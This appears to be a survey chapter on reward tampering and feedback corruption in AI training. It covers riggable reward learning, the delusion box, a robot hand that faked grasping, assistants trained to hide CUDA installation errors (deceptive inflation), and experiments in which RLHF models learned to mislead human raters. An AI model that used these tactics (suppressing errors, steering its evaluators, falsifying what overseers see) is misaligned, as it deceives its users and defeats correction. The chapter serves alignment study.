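Stuart Armstrong, who described agents that avoid asking unwelcome questions, later worked with researchers at DeepMind to define a safe learning process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal is easier to satisfy, so it earns 10 points, while the doctor goal earns 1.

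The learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the expected reward function it will end up with, and unriggable otherwise. For example, if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the world determine the right reward function and the agent only discovers those facts:

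$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Here R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and μ is one way the world might be. The agent's actions affect how much it learns about μ, but not which reward function goes with each μ.

| What the child knows about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process |
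|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but on an unknown answer | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, as if by tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| She will say "banker" and he will say "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing which one to ask. But the parents will sometimes disagree, and then the right career depends on which one the child asks, not on any fact about the world.

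Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can exploit an unriggable learning process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent should earn a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward functions, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the learning process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

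Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function if the set of possible worlds is large enough. An agent would behave the same way under both, so some uninfluenceable process would also lead the chess player to lose on purpose. Making a process uninfluenceable therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right goal, only that the agent doesn't choose which goal it learns.

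Riggable learning can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point, whichever career the child ends up with.

| The child's choice | Score by the banker's reward function | Score by the doctor's reward function | Reward function learned | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

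Asking the father is better by both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a plan that is certain to be worse by every candidate reward function. Not every riggable process leads to such a choice, but each would if its reward functions were suitably relabelled.

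They also trained simple agents to move around a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and one parent on each side. The money was worth 10 points to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 point to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1 points. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, its reward function weighted both careers equally, so it went for the money and scored 4.9 points by that function. By the correct reward function it earned −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to ask her before collecting the money, and the detour lowered its score from 9.9 to 9.5. The agent had to ask because only an answer it had heard could change its reward function, even if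 it already knew what she would say. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to earn 5.2 points, but averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard.

The agent did all this without lying to anyone. The bakery owner's agent could likewise steer its own training by taking each question to whichever of her managers is easiest to please.

Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious problem because developers wanted a person involved so that she could modify the reward function. To rule out rigging, developers would have to define in advance what counts as asking her and what counts as her answer.

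### Learning a preference the agent cannot change

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to base the agent's reward on what the user really wants, treated as a fixed fact that the agent never sees. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this in 2016 with a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent uses the user's behaviour as evidence about her wishes and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It may never find out exactly how much reward it has earned. If it forged a vote, it would spoil its evidence without changing the wishes that determine its reward.

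Everitt and Hutter express the protection as an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\theta\mid\text{feedback})\;\big|\;\pi\big]=P(\theta)$$

Here θ is one possible set of wishes and π is the agent's policy. Whatever the agent plans to do, the average of the beliefs it might hold later equals the belief it holds now. So it can plan to become more certain of what the user wants, but no plan can raise its expected confidence in a particular answer, such as that she wants rocks.

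The robot with the suggestive question shows where this protection can fail. Suppose it starts out 50% sure that its user wants rocks. According to its model of her, she has a 90% chance of answering honestly and a 10% chance of saying "rocks" regardless. It therefore expects a 55% chance of hearing "rocks", which would make it about 91% sure that she wants them, and a 45% chance of hearing "diamonds", which would bring that belief down to zero. The average is 0.55 × 0.91 + 0.45 × 0, or about 0.5, as the identity requires.

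Now suppose that the question actually makes everyone say "rocks". The robot becomes 91% sure that the user wants rocks every time, even if every user wants diamonds. The identity still holds in the robot's own calculations, but they rest on a wrong model of how people answer. With a correct model, the robot would have known that the answer was uninformative and stayed at 50%. The identity therefore rules out deliberate rigging, but the robot can still mislead itself by asking bad questions.

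The agent cannot learn the correct model from experience alone, because it never observes what the user really wants and so cannot tell how often her answers were right. The designers have to supply the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving it from the assumption that the user pursues her goal more or less rationally, but this doesn't cover feedback that the agent has corrupted. A designer who overlooked the difference between the expert and the fool might produce an agent that asks both and averages their answers.

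A wrong model can also make the agent harder to correct. If the agent mistakenly decides that a correction is uninformative, it won't learn from the correction. Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its model of the user's feedback, so that it would have no reason to stop people from repairing the model. They had argued that an agent of this kind would want to keep its user able to teach it, but this benefit also depends on the model being right.

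### Feedback from a world without interference

Armstrong and colleagues describe another way to make learning uninfluenceable, using the example of an envelope that contains the agent's reward function. An agent that has to maximize whatever somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot change what was written. If it has to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own message. A third instruction is to maximize what somebody would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a message, but it cannot learn from the forgery what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

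Everitt and Hutter turn this into a method for designing agents. The designers choose a safe policy, such as one trained in a closed simulation to be less capable than a person. The agent predicts what feedback people would have given if it had followed the safe policy, and works out which reward function that feedback would have produced. It then uses this function to score its actual plans. In the world of the expert and the fool, the safe policy stays in the left half of the map, where only the expert can give feedback. The agent may explore the whole map and meet the fool, but the fool's approval doesn't affect how it scores its plans.

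This method relies less on a theory of when feedback is corrupt, because it uses feedback from an imagined world where the agent has not tampered with anything. But the agent needs to predict that world accurately. It can learn to do so only if people's reactions follow the same stable patterns in the real and imagined worlds, and the prediction may take a lot of computation. For systems that answer questions, Armstrong suggested a version in 2017 that needs less computation and decides at random whether anybody reads an answer.

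Predicted feedback can also be outdated or irrelevant. Suppose the bakery owner's agent discovers a new way of making forecasts, and she corrects the agent because the method worries her. Under the safe policy, the agent would never have tried the method and she would never have made that correction, so the agent may ignore it. The more cautious the safe policy is, the more of her real corrections the agent may ignore.

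Whether an agent learns a hidden preference or predicts untouched feedback, it still has a reason to find out more about what people want. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn her preferences sooner. The definition of uninfluenceable learning does not forbid this, because an honest answer obtained under pressure is still information.

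### Asking people as they were

Under Bill Hibbard's 2015 remedy, the future is judged by people as they were before the agent acted, which also removes the agent's influence over its judges. He wanted to prevent the case he used as an illustration, in which an agent operates on a person's brain to secure its reward.

Hibbard divides the work between two systems. One only observes people and builds a model of them and their world, while simple assistants, each talking to a single person, supply the conversations it learns from. The other system acts. For each future it might bring about, it gives a simulated copy of every person a tour of that future and asks for a score between 0 and 1. Then it averages the scores. The utility function has three arguments:

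$$u(h_m,\,h_x,\,h')$$

The first is the history from which the system learned its model of people, the second sets the point in time from which they judge, and the third is the future they judge. The acting system sets the second equal to the first, so people as they are now judge the future. If the system later altered people's brains, the scores would stay the same, unless present-day people liked or disliked the idea of the alteration.

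Hibbard also fixes the list of judges in advance so that the system can't raise the average by creating people who are easier to please. When someone on the list dies, that person's score becomes 0. If the average left out the dead, the system could gain from the deaths of dissatisfied people, a risk that had already worried him in 2001.

The simulated judges provide the query access that a real person cannot, but the quality of their verdicts depends on how well they are modeled and on the tour they receive. Hibbard admits that people judge a future less accurately by looking at it than by living in it, though he expects that people on the whole would still reject a catastrophe. He also calls his design very intrusive, because it has to watch everybody to learn their values.

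The design's main weakness arises because people's values change for good reasons. Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to run the world by our old values, and he asked whether we would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. The acting system must therefore relearn people's values periodically. He built this relearning into the system's definition because a system free to choose would tend to protect the values it already had. However, each update includes the effects the system has had on people since the last one. If it had made them more submissive, even by accident, the next judges would be more submissive too.

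### Ignoring what happens through the person

An agent that judges the future by the bakery owner's present values can still gain by making her reckless enough to open the second shop. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses this by having the agent also ignore any change it causes in her when it predicts what will happen. The agent would assume that she stays as cautious as she would have been without its influence, so it would predict that the shop never opens, and making her reckless would gain it nothing.

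Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm on purpose. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples. The agent scores an action a by

$$U\big(a,\,Z_{\bar a}\big)$$

where Z is the delicate part of the world and the bar marks a default action. The agent takes into account everything that a would do, except that Z develops as it would have done under the default. In a causal influence diagram, this removes every path from the action to the reward that runs through Z.

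In their simplest test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push that person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The modified agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it expects no gain from pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the modified agent takes the short way. It would not stop to help, because the method only removes a reason to use the person and does not make the agent care about them.

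Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation of systems that recommend articles. Users became more interested in whatever topics the systems showed them, and the researchers treated these interests as delicate. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The interests drifted even when recommendations were completely random, so a system could change them without having any incentive to.

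The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people encounter many competing influences and can think for themselves. This may be too hopeful for someone who spends hours a day with a single system. They also consider the possibility that the articles a user finds most interesting happen to be radicalizing, in which case a system could radicalize him even if it aimed only to interest him.

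When an agent takes more than one step, experiments alone cannot show how much of an effect passes through the person, so designers need extra assumptions or a good simulation. They also have to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues show that predicting untouched feedback and freezing a model of someone's preferences are special cases of their method with different defaults, so both remedies also depend on stability, though their inventors had not acknowledged this.

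### When people's wants really change

Each of these remedies relies on a version of the person that the agent does not influence, and somebody has to choose that version. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. It isn't clear whether the assistant should respect her earlier plan or her present wish.

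The choice is harder if the assistant helped change her mind. An assistant trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues represent such cases by giving the person a different reward function for each state of mind, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change her state of mind. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by all the reward functions she could come to have.

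Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently values being shown them at −100, but once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he values each further exposure at +100. If the system scores each exposure by Bob's values at the time, the first two cancel out and the third puts it 100 points ahead, so over three or more steps the best policy is to convert him. Bob would object to this now, even on behalf of his later self, but would be glad of it afterward.

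Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics gives no reason to side with the first Bob, though most people would. The same numbers could describe a tutor who makes a reluctant pupil study music until the pupil loves it. Whether the influence was legitimate depends on facts that are not in the model.

They compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
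|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even sooner |
| The person at the start | The system holds her to wishes she has outgrown |
| The person as she would have developed without the system | The system cannot help her to grow in better ways, and may still push her in bad ones |
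| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how she develops | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, with the system looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One chosen version, such as a better-informed self | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option |

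Hibbard's use of present-day judges resembles scoring an assistant by what its user wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this choice with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will urge him to become one. But the life of a poet changes him, and he comes to hate it. By his original preferences, the assistant should still keep him writing, however miserable he becomes. The assistant has also changed him a great deal, even though his later feelings don't affect its score.

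The method of Farquhar and colleagues roughly amounts to judging by what the person would want if she had developed without the system. This doesn't hold her to old wishes she would have outgrown on her own. However, Derek would never have become a poet without encouragement, so he would have kept his ambition, and the assistant would still push him into a life he hates. The standard also gives up much of the value of a teacher or therapist, whose job is to help people change in ways they would not have managed alone.

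Carroll and colleagues propose the last option in the table themselves. A policy π is acceptable only if, for every state of mind θ the person could reach,

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\geq\;EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}})$$

EU is expected utility, and inaction means the system does nothing. The system must pick an acceptable policy such that no other acceptable policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others. This rule allows a tutor to influence a pupil if no version of the pupil would mind. But the two Bobs disagree about every exposure, so the system may do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can never act under this rule, its developers should perhaps ask whether to build it.

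The examples are very simple, and the analysis assumes that the system already knows how each version of a person would judge every outcome. The examples show that each standard can fail, but they don't measure how often it would with real people. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because friends and parents manage to help people whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of which preferences should count.

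People also care about how they change. The bakery owner might be happy if a year of sound evidence had made her bolder, but furious to learn that flattery had done it, even if she ended up with the same standards. The model can represent this only indirectly, through the scores she gives to the agent's actions, because none of its reward functions scores the change from one set of wants to another. Carroll and colleagues think that adding such scores might help to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence.

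## Observation tampering, or changing what the evaluator sees

An agent that controls what the bakery owner sees can get five stars for a poor study even if her standards and honesty never change. The earliest mathematical work on this problem was about when an agent would falsify its own observations, and it did not include an evaluator.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave several AIXI-like agents a hypothetical device called a delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to turn whatever the world sends into something else. At each step t the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d for the box, and then observes

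$$o_t = d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

where $o^e$ is what the world sent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of each observation, so it programs the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum. It need not be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ per step without the box, it will start using the box, at the latest, once its confidence P that the box is real satisfies

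$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects 0.6 points per step from honest work therefore needs to be about 71% sure, and it can become more certain than that by exploring the world.

Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that scores a point when its observations show that it has reached a goal. The point loses half its value with each step the agent takes. If the agent could fake those observations with the box in three steps, or actually reach the goal in ten, a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists would be enough to tempt it. An agent that wants to predict its next observation would use the box to show itself something perfectly predictable.

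The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which prefers observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It knows what its own program will make the box display, so watching the display teaches it little, while the world outside can still surprise it. Ring and Orseau conclude that it would not use the box all the time. Their argument depends on the box running an ordinary program, because truly random noise would surprise the agent at every step. They give informal arguments for most of these results, not full proofs.

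"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares the reinforcement learner to a drug user who can still reason and find out what is going on, because it has to fake only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation intact. Agents that pursue a goal or predict their observations, by contrast, have to replace the observations that would tell them about the real environment.

### Pictures taped to a camera

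Everitt and Hutter added a similar opportunity for tampering to their world of rocks and diamonds. The agent now sees only four nearby squares through a camera, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the camera's latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent steps on a certain tile, a picture of a diamond covers one of the four squares in its view and stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with pictures of diamonds and then walking to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth picture, all of them disappear and it can see again.

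The reward function relies on a relationship between what the camera shows and what matters for the task. Everitt and Hutter say that an agent tampers when it changes this relationship beyond the range the designers intended. Turning the camera also changes the reward function's input, but this isn't tampering because designers expect a camera to turn. The definition has to mention what matters for the task because a camera with a photograph in front of it still accurately shows the photograph.

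When an agent can rewrite its reward function, the remedy is to have it judge the future by its present function. Designers can't easily do the same with observations, because nobody can give the agent a program for the complicated relationship between the world and a camera image.

In the gridworld, at least, tampering has a drawback for the agent. It sees through the same camera as the reward function, so once it covers the lens, it can't see where it is going. It would do better to find the goal area and memorize the route first. An agent that shares its observations with the reward function therefore has some reason to keep them accurate while it still needs them to earn more reward.

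This protection disappears with a human evaluator. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent's need for information no longer restrains it when the agent and the reward function have separate observations. The bakery owner looks at her own screen, and the agent doesn't depend on that screen for information. It can read in the log exactly which year of sales is missing, then show her a document with no trace of the gap. Having the facts even helps it predict what she might notice.

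### A robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

A well-known real case comes from early work on learning from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking people to compare pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and a typical comparison took three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

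OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same method, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was in the right part of the picture, which was enough for training to produce the trick without any planning by the robot. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept agents from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But more comparisons from the same camera angle would probably not have helped here, because the reward model had accurately learned the evaluators' own mistake.

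Everitt and Hutter list the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as a real example of observation tampering. It could also count as gaming, since the robot never touched the camera and exploited a view that was already poor. Adding white lines as depth cues worked because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew what information the evaluators lacked. Noticing a trick and identifying the missing information are much harder when the work consists of thousands of lines of logs.

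### Training on what the evaluator believes

Lang and colleagues, whose software assistant can hide its error messages, work out exactly when training will favour such tricks. Let G(s) be the true value to the user of a whole course of events s, O(s) what she observes of it, and B(s′ | O(s)) the probability she then gives to each possible course of events s′. The value she sees in the assistant's work is

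$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Ordinary RLHF treats her comparisons as if she had seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G. It then looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big]$$

This is how good the policy's work looks on average. The user would prefer to maximize J(π), the average of the true values.

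In one example, the assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver alone is worth 1 point to the user, and both together are worth 11. If CUDA fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. If the assistant has suppressed the error message, the total is −5, because the user dislikes hidden failures.

Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. When a log mentions only the driver, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there or that it hid a failure. She therefore values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

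| What the assistant does | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training favours hiding errors, even though the evaluator is better off seeing them. With these values, this holds unless she assigns a hidden failure a probability above five in six. In experiments with a simulated user, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

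Making the user more suspicious can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA works only one time in ten, and she is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention it hides a failure. The assistant should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1 point, but she would score that log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. If the assistant instead tries CUDA and shows any error, her average score is higher, at 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5. Training therefore teaches the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail, because showing the error keeps her from suspecting a hidden failure.

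Lang and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. To define them, they measure how far the user overestimates or underestimates each course of events:

$$E^{+}(s)=\max\big(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^{-}(s)=\max\big(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes the evaluator overestimate its performance more on average and also looks better to her. It shows overjustification if it makes her underestimate its performance less on average but is worth less to her. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An agent that adds 40 pages of raw sales records to a market study just to show that it read them would be doing much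 the same.

They prove that these are the only two ways for training to go wrong in their model, if each course of events always produces the same observations. The reason is simple once the averages are written out:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\overline{E}^{+}(\pi)-\overline{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

Suppose training settles on a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worth less. The last two terms must account for its higher apparent value, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy.

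The model leaves out the danger that an AI may lie to people directly about what it has done. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures her that they are growing. Real people also average over possibilities less neatly than the user in the model does, but the researchers expect that this won't reduce the problem in practice.

### Working back from her beliefs to her wishes

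If developers knew what an evaluator believed the AI was doing, they could take that belief into account when interpreting her feedback. Lang and Forré (2025) apply this idea to the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. An evaluator who praises the hand because she thinks it is holding the ball has shown that she values grasping. The developers could then reward actual grasping, even though the behavior she praised was not grasping.

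This does not always work, even with unlimited feedback and perfect knowledge of her beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that her comparisons determine the true values, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the best policy, exactly when

$$\ker B\,\cap\,\operatorname{im}\Gamma=\{0\}$$

The first set, ker B, contains every change to the values that would average out to zero under each of the beliefs she might form. The second, im Γ, contains every change that could come from giving points to individual states of the world. If a nonzero change is in both sets, adding it to the true values would leave all her choices the same, so developers could not tell from her feedback which values are right.

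The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the developers can infer only the average value of the two cases from the user's choices. If she thinks the cases are equally likely, her choices fit the true values, 11 for each, but they also fit a value of 0 for success with error messages switched on and 22 with them switched off. An assistant trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors, even though the developers had modelled her beliefs perfectly.

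In another example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a package whose installer reports errors but normally prints nothing if it succeeds. A user who is 90% sure that silence means success teaches the assistant to skip NumPy. One who is only 10% sure teaches it to print a long report that she doesn't want. Here the feedback does determine the true values, and when the researchers built the user's beliefs into the training, the assistant learned to install NumPy quietly in both cases. The same correction worked in one of two tests on the CUDA example, a success they attribute to luck.

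When the condition holds, small errors in modelling the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Otherwise, correcting for those beliefs can produce an even worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

Lang and Forré suppose that the evaluator judges work by a set of features, each with its own value, because nobody could list the probabilities a real person gives to every possible course of events, and people don't think that way. For instance, the bakery owner might give 8 points to a study she believes is complete and clear, and 3 to one she believes is clear but incomplete. Completeness is then worth 5 points to her and clarity 3, even if she is wrong about the studies. But if every study she sees looks both complete and clear, developers can learn from her ratings only that the two together are worth 8. An agent that always hides the gaps in its work would also prevent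 its developers from learning how much she minds gaps.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Developers don't need to know her exact features if they have a broader model that can represent everything hers can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is theoretical and still needs experiments.

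### Hiding things for the user's benefit

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that forbidding agents to hide anything from an evaluator could work against her. They study assistants that have exactly the same goals as their user but have to learn what those goals are. An assistant interferes with the user's observations if it could have taken another action that would have had the same effects and given her more information.

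Even the best possible assistant sometimes hides information from the evaluator. Hiding one fact may be its only way to signal something more important that it alone knows. It may also show her less in order to learn her preferences from her choices, although this is unnecessary if she can simply tell it what she prefers. And if she makes more mistakes when she has all the details, hiding some of them may help her decide better.

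Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception. If the user knows the assistant's policy, what she sees may leave her less certain, but she can still judge correctly how likely each possibility is. The owner might reasonably want a two-page summary from an agent she knows will mention any missing data. The summary becomes dangerous when she wrongly assumes the agent will mention it.

### Rewarding the whole history

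Designers can remove the gain from a false picture by basing reward on everything the agent has done and observed, not just on the latest view. If that history included a visit to the tile with the pictures, the reward function could exclude the diamonds that appeared afterwards. Everitt and Hutter show that if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, there is always a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows it. In the gridworld, this function would give reward only if the agent took one step up, walked to the right and then stopped.

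They admit that this is not much use, because a designer who knew the right steps could program the agent to take them. Designers want a reward function that can identify success however the agent achieves it. Such a function has to determine from a long record which observations are reliable, and the record may not contain that information, especially in an unpredictable or unfamiliar world.

A human evaluator faces the same difficulty with a full log. The line about the failed sales file would expose the agent, but the owner would have to find it among thousands of others and understand what it meant. The method also depends on the record being genuine, and an agent that writes its own log can leave the line out.

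### Rewarding what the agent believes

The other remedy uses what the agent knows. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts with the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He bases this judgment on his mental picture of the world, not on what he sees at that moment. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the picture wrong.

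An agent of this kind first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then scores the state of the world as the model represents it:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here h is everything the agent has done and observed, q is the agent's model, and z is one way the hidden parts of the world may have developed. The agent weights the score of each z by the probability that q assigns to z.

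Hibbard tests the idea on a tiny world with three switches that follow a nearly fixed pattern. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace its observations with any values it chooses. At each step, however, the pattern has a 1% chance of slipping, and the agent needs accurate observations to notice. The chance of no slip in 50 steps is about 61%, so the agent expects to guess worse if it falsifies its observations, and it leaves them alone.

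If the pattern always held, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to observe. Hibbard acknowledges this limit, and also that he argues from examples rather than proving the result for a broad class of agents. The agent's model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, which is a more urgent problem than self-delusion.

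An agent's incentive to delude itself also depends on which part of the model it scores. Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe a utility function that gives the maximum score to any state in which a delusion holds the reward at 1. An agent with this function could knowingly delude itself. To remove the incentive, the score must depend only on the underlying state of the world and not on the delusion.

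An agent might still try to make itself believe that there are more diamonds than there are. Everitt and Hutter argue that it would gain nothing by this if it chose its actions by its present beliefs about the future, because it would predict that changing its beliefs puts no diamonds in the goal area.

This remedy would help the bakery owner because the reward no longer depends on what she notices. The agent that hid the failed file believes that a year of data is missing, so a reward based on that belief would be low however complete the document looked. If the agent is rewarded for satisfying her, however, it may still gain by changing her. To avoid this flaw, Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* has people as they are now judge the future.

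Designers also have to find the right belief inside the agent. Hibbard suggests describing what matters in advance, such as a certain person being healthy, and matching the description to something in the learned model, but the match may fail. In the gridworld, the reward function has to distinguish the agent's beliefs about diamonds from its beliefs about pictures of diamonds. If it confuses them, the agent can exploit the mistake.

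The way an agent represents its beliefs can also change. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order of the numbers, an unchanged reward function will reward the opposite of what its designers wanted. As with changes to the reward function, only an agent that considers such changes when planning has a motive to prevent them.

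The agent may not even have the belief that designers need. If they train its model only to predict future observations, keeping track of things those observations never reveal does not help the model predict them. The gridworld avoids this problem because the agent can clear its camera and see the real diamonds again, so remembering where they are is useful.

Human evaluators are involved again when someone has to train the function that reads the agent's beliefs. If the owner trains it by labelling past studies as complete or incomplete, she will label some studies with hidden gaps as complete. The function that best fits her labels may then read the agent's belief about what she will conclude, instead of its belief about the data. The problem of extracting a model's actual knowledge in such cases is called eliciting latent knowledge, and Lang and colleagues described it in 2024 as unsolved.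 Testing the function on studies the owner had judged correctly would not reveal which belief it was reading, because the two beliefs agree on those studies.

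## What happened when models were trained on human approval

If an evaluator can't tell good work from work that only looks good, training on her approval should favour whatever looks best to her. Since 2024 researchers have tested this prediction on language models, usually small ones far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The raters were real people in some experiments and simulated in others. At least one well-known result is weaker than it first appeared.

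### Raters with three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, both now long out of date. One, based on Llama 2, answered questions about long passages. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

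The researchers chose these tasks because they could check which answers were correct. Several careful readers with no time limit had already determined the answers to the questions about the passages, and each coding problem came with about 34 tests.

For the passages, the team hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more when they judged correctly, and nobody told them whether an answer came from before or after training.

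The training reward came from reward models and program tests, not from these people. For the passages, the team tried two reward models. One imitated human ratings of arguments on this task, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, the team rewarded any that passed the two easiest official tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests.

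| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

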